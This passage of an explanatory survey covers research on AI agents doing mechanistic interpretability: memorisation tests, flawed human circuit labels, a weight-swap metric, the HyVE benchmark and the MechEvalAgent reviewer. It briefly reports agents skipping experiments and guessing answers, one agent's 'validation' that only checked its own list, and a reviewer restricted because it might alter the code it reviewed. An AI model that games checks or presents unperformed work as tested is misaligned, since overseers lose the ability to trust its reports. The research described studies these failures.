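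Memorisation is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it named the groups of heads and their roles mostly correctly, but wrongly put two heads in the Duplicate Token group. During the investigation, it never mentioned recognising the task. Claude didn't know the paper on the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but it guessed a similar mechanism from one example.

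To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, they mixed the results with shuffled copies. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once the shuffled part exceeded 70%, so the agent wasn't working from memory alone. Smaller amounts of noise made little difference, possibly because the agent remembered the answer or could still see the pattern.

### When the human label is wrong

Some disagreements turned out to come from errors in the published analysis. For example, one paper had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

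The box-tracking circuit has 40 heads described as fetching the right object. Across 500 examples, 28 of them gave that object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so in only 2% of cases. Several heads' outputs more often favoured a wrong object from the prompt. An agent that described these heads accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately swap the weights that determine what they copy:

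distance = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they copy)

The changes are Jensen–Shannon distances, which measure how much two sets of probabilities differ. In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. If a head's average distance is 0.1 to its own group and 0.2 to the nearest other group, its score is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5.

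| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent (average) | One pass (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping, and the human groups usually beat both. But even the human groups score low, so either their members are only loosely related or the test misses some of what they share. Two heads might do the same job on information in different formats, and a swap would make them look unrelated. The test also doesn't score the explanations, so an agent could group the Name Movers correctly, describe them as detecting punctuation, and still get full marks. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

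### Circuits with a known answer

Another way to keep an agent from relying on memorised papers is to test it on newly built circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, so the function of each of their 163 components was already known. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis, and writes code to test it by ablation or patching. It can try up to three hypotheses per component.

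| Share correct, or score from 0 to 1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of role, from five options | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description of the component | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Always choosing the most common role type would score 0.44. The agents scored clearly higher, but they had more trouble describing exactly what a component did.

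The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample that people checked, the hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were more likely to miss part of the hypothesis.

On 31 of the tasks, the researchers also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same underlying model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did (77%), but like Circuit Detective, it could get the right answer without the experiment. It intervened on the model being studied in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four of the others, it guessed the task from examples and never loaded that model.

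The benchmark's circuits are tiny, with about two components on average, so Khan and colleagues also had the models describe a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a head as causing the answer just because the head's output resembled the answer. One circuit isn't enough to rank the models, but this result is a reason not to rely on scores from artificial circuits.

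### Reviewing becomes the bottleneck

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents, because the experiments run entirely on a computer and ablation can test the findings. He argued that by 2025 agents could run the experiments, but it was hard to know whether to trust them. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list. Tan thinks automation won't advance the field unless people also automate some of the reviewing.

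In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called MechEvalAgent. It reads a project's plan, code and report and checks whether they agree. It also reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tested it on 30 projects: ten where an agent replicated a published result, ten where an agent explored an open question, and ten done by people.

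The automated reviewer agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found and reported another 51 that they had missed. People took an average of 2.2 hours per project. Versions of the reviewer that couldn't run code agreed with people only about 45% of the time, so reading the report is a poor substitute for rerunning the work. More than 90% of the projects, including some written by people, had at least one reproducibility problem.

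The agreement figure comes from a small test. Three of the paper's authors served as the human reviewers, with only one per project. The automated reviewer ran three times, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any run, which makes failures more likely. During development, Bai and colleagues had to restrict the automated reviewer's access to files because it might have changed the code it was reviewing. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such a reviewer.

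The bottleneck is smaller than Tan's argument implies when an agent returns only a list of components. A fixed program can run the ablations and report the numbers, so nobody has to trust the agent's own report. People still have to choose the tests and decide which side effects matter. Explanations need much more review, because a wrong explanation of what an attention head does can fit the same ablation results as the right one.

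### Three ways to find the components

The table compares hand-made analysis with searches that start from scratch for each behaviour, such as ACDC and EAP-IG, and with Khadka's two trained agents.

| | Hand analysis | Search for each behaviour | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A behaviour, prompts and a researcher's hypotheses | Prompt pairs, a metric and a threshold or size | A task label, or prompt pairs with attribution scores |
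| Output | Components, their roles and the order of steps | Components or connections, without roles | Heads or connections, without roles |
| Cost | A great deal of time, often from several researchers | From three passes for EAP to about 20,000 for ACDC | About 2,500 passes per behaviour for pruning, after 614,400 in training |
| Side effects measured | Seldom | Only if someone adds them, as in the search for toxic text | On ordinary text for single heads, not for pruning |
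| Known failures | Labels that don't fit every head; most of the model's mistakes left unexplained | Missed backups; results that depend on the threshold; most mistakes on IOI left unexplained | Name Movers missed when ablating single heads; pruning can't recover connections discarded beforehand |
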